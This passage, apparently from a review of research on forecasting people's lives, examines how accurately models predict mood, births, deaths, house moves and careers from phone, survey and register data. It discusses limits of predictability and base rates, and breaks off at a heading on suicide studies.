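Suppose that differences between people's averages account for 60% of the variation in scores. A model that always predicted each person's average would correlate with the scores at √0.60, or 0.77, without predicting any of the changes from week to week. DeMasi and colleagues found this problem in mood research, and it affects any study that pools repeated scores from the same people.

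The studies of posts, clinic text and private messages above compare people with one another. The diary study by Ringwald and colleagues, discussed earlier, is unusual in also reporting how well models follow one person's changes, and its models did worse at this than at telling people apart. Evidence from sensors about change within a person is mixed. *OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which time spent at home was associated with later depressive symptoms, and another in which changes in a person's phone and social media use had mostly small and nonsignificant links with later depression or anxiety.

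Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning*, found that language models generally did worse than both deep-learning models and older methods at forecasting students' mental health from phone data. The study covered 215 Dartmouth students between 2017 and 2022. Each model used one week of phone data to predict whether a student's PHQ-4 score at the end of the following week would be normal, mild, moderate or severe. The best model, a transformer trained on the sensor data, had a macro-F1 of 0.58, compared with about 0.19 for always predicting "normal". The language models, GPT-4.1 and three sizes of Qwen3, did better with a few examples in the prompt than with fine-tuning.

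Giving the deep-learning models each student's identity raised macro-F1 by more than 0.3. The models could have learned how each student's behavior changes before a bad week, or just which students usually have bad weeks. A rule that always predicts each student's most common level would help distinguish these explanations, but Feng and colleagues don't list one among their methods.

Ji and colleagues' system, released in November 2026, predicts whether a student's depression and anxiety have each improved, stayed the same or worsened between two PHQ-4 questionnaires at least 50 days apart. It uses the student's answers to the first questionnaire and sensor data from the periods before each one. Four copies of a language model, with findings from published research in their prompts, each compare the two periods for one kind of behavior (sleep, physical activity, movement between places, or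 phone use). A fifth copy combines their reports, and a sixth turns the result into a predicted change on the questionnaire.

The system matched or beat the best conventional models, even though they were trained on examples from other people and it was not. With all four language models tested, it also did better than simply giving the model the data. Because the sensor data run up to the second questionnaire, the system is inferring a change that has already happened rather than predicting a future one.

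The labels are noisy, because each scale has only two questions and a one-point difference on either can count as improving or worsening. The first score also strongly predicts the change. Someone who scores 0 out of 6 can't improve, someone who scores 6 can't get worse, and people with unusually high scores tend to have lower ones next time. A rule that used only the first score would therefore beat chance, and the sensors are useful only to the extent that they improve on that rule.

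## Predicting births, deaths and other life events

Forecasts of births, deaths and house moves are made years ahead rather than days or weeks, and most use surveys and official registers instead of posts or phone data. These records cover much that online traces miss. A national register has the dates of a person's addresses, jobs and marriages, and a long-running survey also records health, plans and relationships. If forecasts from such records are only moderately accurate, forecasts from a month of someone's messages will probably be no better, unless the messages mention the event itself.

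### Six outcomes at age 15

The Fragile Families Challenge was a competition to predict how the lives of American families would turn out. The organizers used a study of children born in large cities around 2000, with a deliberately high share of unmarried parents. Teams received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the child's first nine years. The data included interviews with both parents, test scores, teachers' reports and interviewers' notes on the home. (Almost three quarters of the cells were empty, partly because the questionnaires skip questions that don't apply to a family.)

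The teams had to predict six things about the family when the child was 15: the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (perseverance), material hardship, eviction, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. They could learn from the outcomes of half the families, and the organizers kept three eighths of the families for the final test. As *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports, 160 teams built models. The organizers scored them by

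R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²,

where the average comes from the training families. Predicting that average for everyone scores about 0, and perfect predictions score 1.

The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The best models therefore reduced the typical error by about 11% for grades and less than 3% for eviction.

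The competition's baseline was a regression on four variables. Three described the mother when the child was born (her education, marital status, and race or ethnicity), and the fourth was the outcome at age 9, or something close to it. Despite thousands of further variables and much more complicated methods, even the best submissions were only marginally better than this baseline, according to Princeton Insights' *How predictable are life trajectories?* (2020).

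### Lives as sequences of tokens

One possible reason for these results is that 4,242 families are too few for a model to learn from. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) drew on records of millions of Danes. Its model, life2vec, is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, but its input is an artificial language instead of Danish or English.

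Each register entry from 2008 to 2015 becomes a short "sentence" of tokens. A job record might include an occupation, industry, municipality and one of 100 income levels. Occupation code 9210 becomes the token POS_9210. A hospital record includes a diagnosis and the urgency of the visit. The model also receives the date of each event and the person's age, and accepts up to 2,560 tokens per person.

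The model first learns to fill in hidden tokens and to recognize when events are in the wrong order, which teaches it how events relate to one another. For instance, it arranged the 100 income levels from lowest to highest, although the tokens didn't indicate which incomes were larger. The researchers then train it to predict a particular outcome.

The main outcome was whether someone aged about 35 to 55 would die in the four years after January 1, 2016. The sample excluded older people, whose deaths are easier to predict from age alone. life2vec scored 0.41 on a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, adjusted for people whose fate was unknown because they had emigrated or gone missing. This was 11% better than the baselines, which included life tables, logistic regression and an older type of neural network.

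The result measures how well the model separates people who died within four years from people who didn't. The model does not estimate a date of death, although press coverage called it a "death calculator", and 0.41 does not mean that it predicted 41% of deaths. The coefficient depends on how common deaths are in the test. If half the people in a group die, a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 70.5% scores 0.41. If only 1% die, the same model scores 0.09, and about 98% of the people it flags survive.

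life2vec did better for people with more health events on record, as one would expect. Savcisens and colleagues also looked at five people who died although the model had placed them among or close to those at lowest risk. Two had accidents, and the others died of brain cancer, cervical cancer and a heart attack. An accident leaves no trace in earlier tax and hospital records, and a cancer may leave none until a doctor finds it.

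Delphi-2M, which Shmatko and colleagues introduced in *Nature* in 2025, uses a similar approach for disease. It uses a person's past diagnoses, and their age at each, to estimate how likely each of more than 1,000 diseases is to come next, and when. The researchers trained it on about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and tested it unchanged on 1.9 million Danes. It was about as accurate as existing models built for single diseases, so the advance is mainly that one model covers many diseases, not that it predicts any one of them much better. Like the Facebook studies in the previous section, it predicts recorded diagnoses, not the start of an illness.

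### Who will have a child?

PreFer, the Dutch birth-prediction competition, is the most thorough test of predicting a single life event. Entrants used data up to the end of 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Sivak and colleagues chose births partly because official records capture them with little error.

In the first phase, 147 researchers in 41 teams submitted 69 models based on a long-running Dutch household survey. The survey had more than 30,000 variables, including people's health, values, relationships and plans for children, but only 987 people with known outcomes were available for training and 395 for the test. In the second phase, 12 teams used official registers, some going back to 1995, that covered almost 6 million people. The registers didn't record people's plans, but they did record households, addresses, education,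 jobs and income, and they linked people to their relatives, neighbors and colleagues. Teams trained their models on about 4 million people, and the organizers tested them on more than a million others. Members of the same household were kept in the same set, so that a model couldn't be trained on one parent's data about a birth and tested on the other's.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | AUC |
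|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers: basic demographics | 12% | 49% | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Registers: best model | 64% | 55% | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Survey: basic demographics | 18% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Survey: plans for children only | 55% | 76% | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Survey: best model | 66% | 91% | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Out of every 1,000 people in the register test, 150 had a child. The best model flagged about 175 people, 96 of them correctly, so it missed 54 people who had a child and wrongly flagged 79 who didn't. It classified 87% of people correctly, only two percentage points more than if it had predicted that nobody would have a child. In the survey test, 223 out of every 1,000 people had a child, and the best model flagged about 162 people, 147 of them correctly. It wrongly flagged far fewer people than the register model did, but it also missed about a third of those who had a child.

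The same team won both phases with boosted decision trees, a conventional method that adds up the predictions of many small trees. The team chose the variables largely by hand, 86 for the survey and about 100 for the registers.

Sivak and colleagues note that the best models' F1 scores were three times those of the demographic baseline, which used age, sex, education, partnership, and the number and ages of a person's children. This comparison overstates the models' advantage because the baseline flagged only people whose estimated chance of having a child was above 50%, and few people reach that level when only 15% have one. Several teams, including the winner on the registers, instead chose the cut-off that gave them the highest F1. AUC, which needs no cut-off, showed a substantial but smaller improvement, from 0.79 to 0.89 on the registers.

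### Asking people about their plans

A baseline that used only people's stated plans was much harder to beat. The organizers combined two survey questions, whether someone expected to have more children and within how many years they hoped to have the next one, into one variable with nine categories. Only 38% of the submitted models beat this baseline. Removing people's plans from the winning survey model lowered its F1 from 0.76 to 0.65. A model that used every available variable from recent years fell further, from 0.71 to 0.54, even though it still had thousands of other answers.

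People don't always carry out their plans. Those who hoped for a child in three years' time were much less likely to have one by the end of 2023 than those who hoped for one within a year or two. Some may not have started trying, and others may have wanted to find a partner first. But of 337 partnered women who said they expected no more children, only 12 had a child.

Some of these forecasts were inferences about existing pregnancies. One of the nine categories was for people who were already expecting a baby, and most children born before October 2021 had been conceived by the end of 2020. Register data might also reflect a pregnancy, for instance if a couple had just moved in together. The best register model found a larger share of the births in the first months of 2021 than of later births, with the steepest drop early in the period. Scoring only births in 2022 and 2023 would better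 measure how well the model forecasts decisions that people have not yet made.

The survey model's lead over the register model is partly due to the different base rates, 22% and 15%. After Sivak and colleagues made the base rates equal, the survey model's F1 was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.69), a range that includes the register model's 0.59. But when they tested both models on the same people, the survey model still had a lower average squared error (0.09 versus 0.12). A thousand people's answers to the right questions were therefore at least as useful as the official records of 4 million people.

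### Turning a register into a book of life

A fine-tuned language model came close to winning the register phase, with an F1 of 0.57. Its team first had to turn the registers into text, using a method described in *The Book of Life approach* (Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025).

The conventional models need a table with one row per person and the same columns for everyone, which makes it hard to represent a person's life history. Suppose James moves from his parents' home in Amsterdam to Leeuwarden, returns after six months and moves in with Lisa. A table with columns for his latest address and number of moves would leave out the order of events and everything about Lisa. The organizers' ready-made table recorded only each person's household type at the end of 2019 and 2020.

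A "book of life" records a person's history as text. In one of the paper's examples, a row in the household register contains a person's ID number, a household type coded 3, a role coded 1, two dates and the ID numbers of the other members. Software looks up the codes and writes that between those dates Johan lived with Mary and Anne, as a parent in an unmarried couple's household with children. It does the same for jobs, addresses and education, then sorts the sentences by date.

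The researchers use a "recipe" to set which registers to use, how far back to go and how to word each entry. The recipe can also add other people's histories, so that James's book contains a book about Lisa. The team wrote over 100 million books about 4 million people while testing different recipes.

A language model can then use what it has already learned from other text, such as the fact that Leeuwarden is smaller than Amsterdam, or what it might mean when someone moves back to their home town after a few months.

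For the competition, the team fine-tuned the small Llama 3.1 8B on books of about 1,000 tokens, or three pages. Each book contained basic demographic facts, the person's latest household and their last ten addresses, plus a short phrase giving the chance of a birth as estimated by boosted decision trees trained on the organizers' table.

According to Sivak and colleagues, the team attributes its score of 0.57 mainly to the phrase giving the trees' prediction, and the model did worse in the team's own tests when the books left it out. In another entry, the books contained the winning model's prediction instead. That entry scored 0.50, while the winning model scored 0.59, so the language model would have done better by copying the prediction it was given. *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, by Satish, Hafner and colleagues, reports that the language model was more accurate than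 a simple demographic benchmark when it used the books, but that benchmark is easy to beat here.

This was a limited test, because the submitted books left out jobs and income and the team had little computing time. The team also couldn't use the strongest commercial models, because the registers can't leave a secure system. Princeton AI Lab's *The Book of Life* describes the long-term goal of training models on millions of books, some running from birth to death, and having them write what comes next. But a transformer trained from scratch on 19 million life sequences, much as life2vec was, has also reached only 0.57 in PreFer so far.

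### House moves and careers

Text has worked better in Sweden. Stark, Sopasakis and colleagues (2025), in *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility*, converted the records of 6.99 million people from 2001 to 2013 into text and predicted who would move to another municipality by 2017. One advantage of text was that it made records easier to compare across Sweden's 2007 change of industry codes, because the old and new codes for the same work have similar descriptions even though the codes themselves are unrelated.

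Qwen3 0.6B, a very small language model, predicted who would move with a precision of 0.467, averaged over all cut-offs. A logistic regression on counts of words and word pairs in the same texts scored 0.409, and guessing scores 0.136, the share of people who moved. The two models tied on balanced accuracy at 0.732, at the cut-offs used. Qwen flagged fewer people, and 42.5% of those it flagged moved, compared with 30.6% for the regression, but it found fewer of the movers.

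Much of the signal comes from simple facts such as age and past moves. The average age was 27 for movers and 40 for everyone else. The published figures also imply that about 27% of people who had moved between 2001 and 2013 moved again, compared with 8% of those who hadn't. One of the neural networks still scored higher with the full history (0.429) than with only a profile of each person's circumstances at the start (0.348).

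This method also suits careers, because language models have already learned what job titles mean. *LABOR-LLM* (2024) describes a language model fine-tuned on survey data rewritten to look like résumés. The fine-tuned model predicted people's next occupation better than all earlier models.

### The next event and its date

*LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to whole lives. Its data came from 65,606 participants in a long-running German household survey, far fewer people than life2vec needed. The researchers wrote each event, such as starting work as a mechanical engineer at 24, as a line of text giving its type, details and year and the person's age. They fine-tuned Mistral Small 3.1, an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters, on data from four fifths of the people and tested it on the rest.

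In the main test, the model is given a record of a person's life up to some point and predicts which of 20 types of event comes next and at what age.

| Model | Right event | Right event and age | Average error in age when the event is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% | 1.15 years |
| Boosted decision trees | 58.2% | 15.0% | 1.78 years |
| Regression | 52.9% | 8.6% | 2.22 years |
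| Transformer trained from scratch | 50.4% | 8.8% | 2.81 years |

LifeSentence was only 3.4 percentage points better than boosted trees at predicting the event, but more than twice as likely to get both the event and the age right. (The abstract calls this a threefold improvement, but 35.3% is about 2.4 times 15.0%.)

Much of this difference probably comes from how the baselines predict age. The boosted trees use one model to predict the event and a separate regression to predict the age, and the regression gives an average. If a 24-year-old woman is equally likely to change jobs at 25 or have a child at 31, the regression predicts 28, which is wrong in both cases. LifeSentence generates the event and the age in one answer, so it can pair "child" with 31.

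The errors fit this explanation, since predicting an average age often gives an answer that is close but seldom exact. When the boosted trees got the event right, their predicted age was off by 1.78 years on average, but it was exactly right 26% of the time, compared with 57% for LifeSentence. The neural baselines were also handicapped because their software placed every event at least half a year after the last one, and many events in these records happen in the same year as the one before. A fairer baseline would predict the most likely age separately for each type of event.

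LifeSentence also had more information than the baselines. Its input included occupations, qualifications and diagnoses, while theirs was mostly event types, ages and a few summary figures.

Some of the events are easy to predict. After a person starts military service, the next event is nearly always the end of that service. The researchers also added a retirement at 67 for anyone with no earlier retirement on record, so a model could get credit for predicting an event they had filled in by rule. Every test case has a next event, so a model never has to predict whether anything will happen at all, which is what made PreFer difficult.

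LifeSentence was much less accurate over longer periods. When predicting the date of a person's next event of a given type, it was off by 4.23 years on average and came within a year only 21% of the time. It also predicts a single future for each person, without estimating how likely that future is.

### One essay at age 11

RiotIQ's *Large language models predict cognition and education*, a forum post about a 2025 paper by Wolfram, reports that an essay of about 250 words, written at age 11, explained between 37% and 59% of the variation in academic achievement. That corresponds to correlations of 0.61 to 0.77, much higher than those for personality in earlier sections. For intelligence at age 11, a teacher's assessment was the best single predictor, explaining 62% of the variation. Adding the essay and genetic data to the teacher's assessment raised this to 70%.

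Kua and colleagues used writing by the same British children to forecast depression, with far weaker results. An essay's vocabulary, spelling and grammar directly show some of the ability that school tests measure, but an essay by a cheerful 11-year-old contains little about her mood at 23.

Predicting achievement at 11 from an essay written at 11 is also an inference rather than a forecast. The post gives one range for academic achievement and doesn't separate school results at the time from later qualifications. The essay probably helps to forecast these qualifications too, because children who do well at 11 tend to stay in education longer, but the range doesn't show how much it helps.

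### Why some events are easier to predict

An event is easier to predict once the process leading to it has begun. A pregnancy comes before a birth, and an illness often comes before a death. When a person's next event was death, LifeSentence predicted it 29.8% of the time, compared with 10.3% for boosted trees. When LifeSentence missed a death, it nearly always predicted a diagnosis instead, so even its errors usually reflected the person's failing health.

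Other events are predictable because schools, armies and pension systems set their order and often the age at which they happen. LifeSentence's errors in dating the end of military service, for example, were close to zero. Relationships follow no set timetable, and divorce was hard to predict for every model in that study.

How well an event can be predicted also depends on who makes the decision. People largely decide for themselves whether to try for a child, so asking them helps predict births. An eviction or a layoff depends on a landlord or an employer, and a survey of the family contains almost nothing about either. School grades change slowly, and the same child's earlier results are available to predict from.

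Rare yes-or-no events also get low R² scores even when a model estimates the risks perfectly. Suppose that half of all families have a 2% chance of eviction and the other half a 10% chance. A model that predicted every family's exact risk would have an R² of only 0.03, but an AUC of 0.68. Part of the gap between the scores for grades and for eviction therefore comes from the type of outcome rather than from how much the data reveal about each family.

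## Why accuracy levels off

The six outcomes in the Fragile Families Challenge are too few to show that lives in general are hard to predict, since the organizers might have picked unusually difficult ones. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, therefore used data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from household income to whether a child had ever taken honors courses. They trained up to 15,160 models per outcome. Most outcomes were not very predictable, and the winning models were typically little better than an extremely simple benchmark even for the most predictable ones.

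These were conventional models, each using at most 50 variables and trained on about 2,000 families, so other methods or a larger sample might improve accuracy. The size of the improvement depends on where the error comes from.

### Two kinds of error

Lundberg and colleagues split a model's expected squared error into two parts. If Y is the outcome, X is all the data about a person, and f(X) is the model's prediction, then

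E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − E[Y|X])²] + E[(E[Y|X] − f(X))²],

where E[Y|X] is the average outcome among all people with the same data. The first term on the right is the irreducible error, which is the spread of outcomes among people whose data are identical. The second is the learning error, the gap between the model's predictions and those averages.

Suppose 100 children have identical records at age 9. At 15, half of them have a grade average of 3.5 and half have 2.5. The best prediction for every child is 3.0, which has a squared error of 0.25. A model that predicts 3.2 has an error of 0.09 for one half and 0.49 for the other, or 0.29 on average. The extra 0.04 is learning error, the only part that better training could remove. But if all the stronger students had a grandparent who helped with homework, and none of the others did, a survey question about that help would cut the irreducible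 error from 0.25 to zero.

To find out what the Challenge data had missed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose child's grades were far from the winning model's prediction. The model predicted a grade average of 3.04 for a girl they call Lola, who got 3.75. Her mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, but an elderly neighbor looked after Lola before school, and her grandparents gave her an address that got her into a better school. The survey had not measured this support. Another girl, Hennessey, got 1.25 instead of the predicted 2.71. She and her mother fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out. At age 9 Hennessey had described their relationship as "not very close", the lowest of four options, so the model could not distinguish her from children whose mothers were merely distant.

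Such stories plausibly explain one child's grades, but they are weak evidence that the missing fact would improve predictions for other children. Many children with helpful neighbors get poor grades. The researchers found no short list of extra questions they thought would have helped much.

Collecting data on more people reduces the learning error but not the irreducible error. Collecting more variables can reduce the irreducible error, but it also gives the model more to learn. Lundberg and colleagues imagine an expert who cuts the survey's 12,942 variables to 1,000 and includes only each variable's individual effect and interactions between pairs. The model would still have to estimate 500,500 weights from 2,121 families.

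Adding variables doesn't always bring diminishing returns, however. *When Should we Expect Non-Decreasing Returns from Data in Prediction Tasks?* (2025) trained an algorithm on a well-known set of film ratings and found that returns kept increasing up to 2,000 variables. But those variables were all ratings of other films, so they provided much the same kind of information, unlike the answers in a survey of family life.

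### The dispute over "irreducible"

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that error called "irreducible" is only ever irreducible with a particular set of data. They distinguish epistemic error, which comes from lack of knowledge, from aleatoric error, which comes from true randomness. Epistemic error includes the effects of badly measured outcomes, missing or badly measured predictors, and models of the wrong form. Nobody can tell when all epistemic error has been removed, so poor predictions in a prediction challenge don't prove that the outcome was random.

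This is correct, and the grandparent example shows why. It also conflicts less than it seems to with Lundberg and colleagues, who define irreducible error as fixed by the chosen data and outcome, and say that changing the task can reduce it. The two papers differ more in what they expect. Lundberg and colleagues expect low accuracy to be normal for forecasts of life outcomes from surveys, while Yan and Rahal write that newer work with registers, essays and more computing power is beginning to allow high accuracy.

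The evidence since then mostly favors the first view, at least for births, which were hard to forecast even from the official records of 4 million people. But Yan and Rahal's argument doesn't depend on any one result, because whenever a forecast fails, one can suppose that some unmeasured fact would have made it accurate. This makes the argument hard to refute, but also not very informative about any particular outcome. A better approach is to estimate part of the effect of chance without using the models' errors.

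### A ceiling for birth forecasts

Sivak and colleagues did this for PreFer, the Dutch birth-prediction competition, by simulating a population in which only luck was unknown.

1. They created artificial people by sampling from 1,231 real women in the survey and copying each woman's age, partnership status, and whether she wanted a child within three years.
2. Everyone with a partner and a wish for a child tried to conceive every month. The simulation gave each of them a random level of fertility and a random age of sterility, then decided by chance whether she conceived in a given month and whether the pregnancy ended in a birth.
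3. Nobody else had a child, except for some partnered people whose contraception failed. The simulation chose them at random.
4. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to some of these people, using age, partnership and intention, and tested it on the rest.

The regression had every fact that mattered in the simulation except the random draws, so its remaining errors were due to chance. A more flexible model gave almost the same scores.

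The result depends on what share of births come from contraceptive failure. About 17% of Dutch births are unplanned, but some of those happen because people used no contraception, which may be partly predictable. The researchers therefore tried a range of values for this share.

| | F1, survey | F1, registers |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling if 1% of births come from contraceptive failure | 0.94 | 0.96 |
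| Ceiling if 17% do | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Best model in the competition | 0.76 | 0.59 |

For the survey, the best model falls short of the ceiling model only in recall. Both have a precision of 91%, but the best model identified only 66% of the people who had a child, compared with between 83% and 98% for the ceiling model.

The gap shows that the luck of conception, pregnancy and contraception can't explain all of the models' errors. But a better model might not be able to close it, because the simulation leaves out most of the other ways chance affects births. Nobody in the simulation splits up, loses a job or changes their mind, and everyone who wants a child starts trying immediately. Predictions based only on people's stated plans in the real survey had an F1 of 0.64, far below the score for predictions based on the simulated people's plans, ages and partnerships. Much of the gap therefore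 exists because what people say they want differs from what happens over the next three years, and no one knows how much of that difference a model could predict.

For these reasons, Sivak and colleagues think their ceiling is more likely to be too high than too low. It could still be too low, because some differences in fertility that they treat as random might be predictable from genes or medical records.

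*Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) examined predictions of how widely posts spread on Twitter, rather than of how individuals behave. The best model on real data explained less than half of the variation in spread. In a simulation, a model with perfect knowledge of the network and of each post's quality could do much better, but a small error in estimating quality substantially lowered the limit on accuracy.

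### Whether more people would help

Sivak and colleagues also tested whether the competition's datasets were too small by retraining the best register model on random samples of different sizes. With a sample as small as the survey's, its F1 was 0.50. Accuracy rose with sample size, but the gains became marginal after about 100,000 people, even though nearly 4 million more were available. For the survey model, they enlarged the training set from 987 people to 1,688 by using registers to fill in missing outcomes. The gains shrank after about 1,000 people.

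These learning curves describe two particular models, both boosted trees with hand-picked variables. A model that used the full sequence of a person's jobs and addresses would have more to learn and might keep improving with larger samples. One of the paper's experiments suggests that more training data can still help. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.65 when both used the same kinds of variables, but only if the register model had trained on all 4 million people. Samples of 50,000 or 500,000 gave no improvement. Using all the register variables raised the F1 to 0.68. The test included only 395 people, so differences this small are uncertain.

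Different methods also failed on the same people. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child, and combining models didn't improve the scores. These results are equally consistent with the registers lacking the necessary facts and with those births being due to luck.

### Limits calculated from entropy

For behavior that repeats, such as moving around a city, researchers can estimate a limit on accuracy without simulating anything or building a prediction model. *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010) did this with three months of phone records from 50,000 people. The records gave the nearest phone tower each time someone used their phone, and the researchers divided the three months into one-hour intervals.

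They first estimated each person's entropy S, which measures how uncertain her next location is, given her past ones. An entropy of S bits is the uncertainty of a choice among 2^S equally likely places. A typical person might visit about 64 places, but her entropy was only 0.8 bits, which corresponds to fewer than two equally likely places.

The next step turns uncertainty into accuracy. Suppose the best guess is right with probability Π, and there are N possible places. The uncertainty is greatest when the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other N − 1 places, so

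S ≤ −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1).

This is Fano's inequality. The limit on accuracy is the highest Π that satisfies it, which is 0.93 for S = 0.8 and N = 64. Most people's limits were close to 0.93, whether they usually stayed within ten kilometers or traveled hundreds.

Song and colleagues did not predict anyone's location with 93% accuracy, although the university's press release was headlined *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010). They say that making such predictions was beyond their goals. Guessing that each person was at their usual place for that hour of the week was right about 70% of the time, and about 90% at night. The 93% figure also relies on extrapolation, because a typical user's location was unknown for about 70% of hours. The researchers checked the extrapolation on 100 people with complete hourly records.

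The limit also depends on how researchers divide time and space. Suppose a woman moves between places four times a day. With one-hour periods, predicting that she will stay where she was in the previous period is right 20 times out of 24, or 83%. With five-minute periods, the same rule is right 284 times out of 288, or 99%, though it never predicts a move. Larger areas have a similar effect, since a trip within one area doesn't count as a move, and each tower in this study covered about 3 square kilometers. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (2016) concludes that the high limits in earlier work mostly reflect people staying where they are.

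Even for a fixed grid, the calculated limit can be too low or too high. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) points out that short records usually make entropy look too high, which makes the limit too low. The calculation also assumes that a person's less likely destinations are all equally likely, which can make the limit too high. Xu, Bi and colleagues explain in *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) that this assumption distorts the result more when a few of these places are much likelier than the rest.

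Yan and Rahal's objection also applies here. Song and colleagues call 93% a fundamental limit, but it applies only to predictions from past locations. A model that could also read a message inviting the woman to the cinema would not be bound by that limit.

### What a person's contacts reveal

Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, applied the same method to language. They collected the tweets of 927 people and of the 15 accounts each person mentioned most, about 31 million tweets in total. The target was the person's next word. They estimated entropy with

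h = N log₂ N / ΣΛᵢ,

where N is the number of words and Λᵢ is the length of the shortest string starting at word i that has not appeared earlier. People who repeat themselves have long matches and low entropy. To measure what contacts reveal, the researchers looked for matches in the contacts' earlier tweets instead of the person's own.

A person's own past tweets gave an average limit on accuracy of about 53%, and the tweets of eight or nine contacts together gave about the same. Extrapolating to unlimited contacts gave a limit of 61%, or 64% with the person's own tweets added. Since 61 is about 95% of 64, the paper concludes that a platform could have about 95% of the achievable accuracy for someone who had deleted their account.

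But much of that 61% doesn't depend on knowing the person. When Bagrow and colleagues replaced the contacts with random strangers, or with random tweets posted at the same times, the limit was still 51%, because everyone uses common English phrases and many people discuss the same news. Real contacts raise the limit by about 10 points, and real contacts plus the person's own tweets raise it by about 13. By this measure, the contacts supply about 75% of the information about the individual, not 95%.

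That is still a lot, but the researchers identified the contacts from the person's own tweets. If someone had never joined, a platform would have to find her friends another way. Bagrow and colleagues acknowledge that her friends might also write differently if she weren't there to talk to. And the limit applies to guessing the next word, which will often be "the" or "to", not to guessing someone's politics or plans.

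Recent tweets were particularly informative. Ignoring a person's tweets from the previous four hours lowered the limit by 1.4%, nearly as much as the 1.9% increase from adding their closest contact's tweets.

### Events after the forecast

Some causes of an outcome happen after the data end. Bella, a girl in Lundberg and colleagues' interviews, had a happy childhood and two employed parents. Then her father died, and she later dropped out of school. A survey that ended when she was 9 could at most have helped estimate the risk of his death.

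Smaller events can also make a prediction wrong. Charles, who attended an online school, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but got 1.75. He usually worked upstairs where his parents could see him, but that term he worked in the basement and often played video games. When his mother found out, she moved him back upstairs, and his grades recovered. A forecast of his average over several years would probably have been much closer.

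The longer the forecast period, the more likely it is that some event will overturn the forecast. If the chance of this is 1% each month, 99% of forecasts still hold after one month but only 48% after six years. Yan and Rahal make the same point about voting, which is easier to predict for the next election than for the third one from now. Updating the forecast with newer data helps, but the update may come too late to be useful.

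### People who react to a prediction

PreFer's teams made their predictions in 2024 about births between 2021 and 2023, so the people they studied could not react to the predictions. Outside research, people usually want a forecast so that they can act on it, and acting on it can change the outcome.

Suppose a model identifies 100 students who each have a 60% chance of failing a course, and the school gives them tutoring that halves the risk. About 30 fail instead of 60. The model's precision appears to have dropped from 60% to 30%, although it correctly estimated their risk without tutoring. If the school then retrains the model on these results without recording who had tutoring, the new model will predict a lower risk for such students, and the school may stop helping them.

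Acting on a forecast can also make it come true. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge her more interest, which makes it harder for her to repay.

Telling people what a model predicts about them can also make the prediction wrong. Suppose a model predicts whether a woman will go home or to the cinema tonight, and she decides to prove it wrong. She will do the opposite of whatever she hears, so either prediction will be wrong if she is told. The model could still be right if she didn't hear its prediction.

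A probability can still be accurate if it allows for her reaction. Suppose the woman has an 80% chance of going home if nobody tells her anything, and a chance of

0.9 − 0.5p

after hearing a forecast of p. A forecast of 80% lowers her actual chance to 50%, so it is wrong. The only forecast that remains correct once she has heard it is 60%, since 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. It is well calibrated, but it tells her less than the 80% that would have been right if she had never heard it. To find it, the model would need to know how she reacts to forecasts, and records of people who never saw one contain no direct evidence of that.

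## Base rates and what a risk score says about one person

When an outcome is rare, most of the people a model flags will not have it, even if the model ranks people well by risk. Suicide is the best-studied example, and both false alarms and missed cases have serious consequences.

### From a model's accuracy to a person's chances

Sensitivity and specificity describe how a model treats people whose outcome is already known. A flagged person wants to know the reverse, which is how likely the outcome is given the flag. Bayes' rule gets from one to the other. If p is the base rate, the model correctly flags a share p × sensitivity of the population and wrongly flags a share (1 − p) × (1 − specificity). The positive predictive value is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

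PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95% screens one million people.

| Base rate | People with the outcome | True alarms | False alarms | Flagged people who have the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 49,995 | 0.1% |
| 2% | 20,000 | 10,000 | 49,000 | 17% |
| 16% | 160,000 | 80,000 | 42,000 | 66% |

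The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, because in every row most people don't have the outcome, but the number of true alarms grows 1,600-fold.

The same rule is simpler in terms of odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity).

The last fraction is the positive likelihood ratio, which is 0.50 / 0.05 = 10 for this model. A flag multiplies anyone's odds by ten, whatever the base rate. At a base rate of 2%, the odds rise from 2:98 to 20:98, which is a probability of 17%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a flagged person's risk is still only about 1 in 1,000.

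### Fifty-three studies of suicide and self-harm

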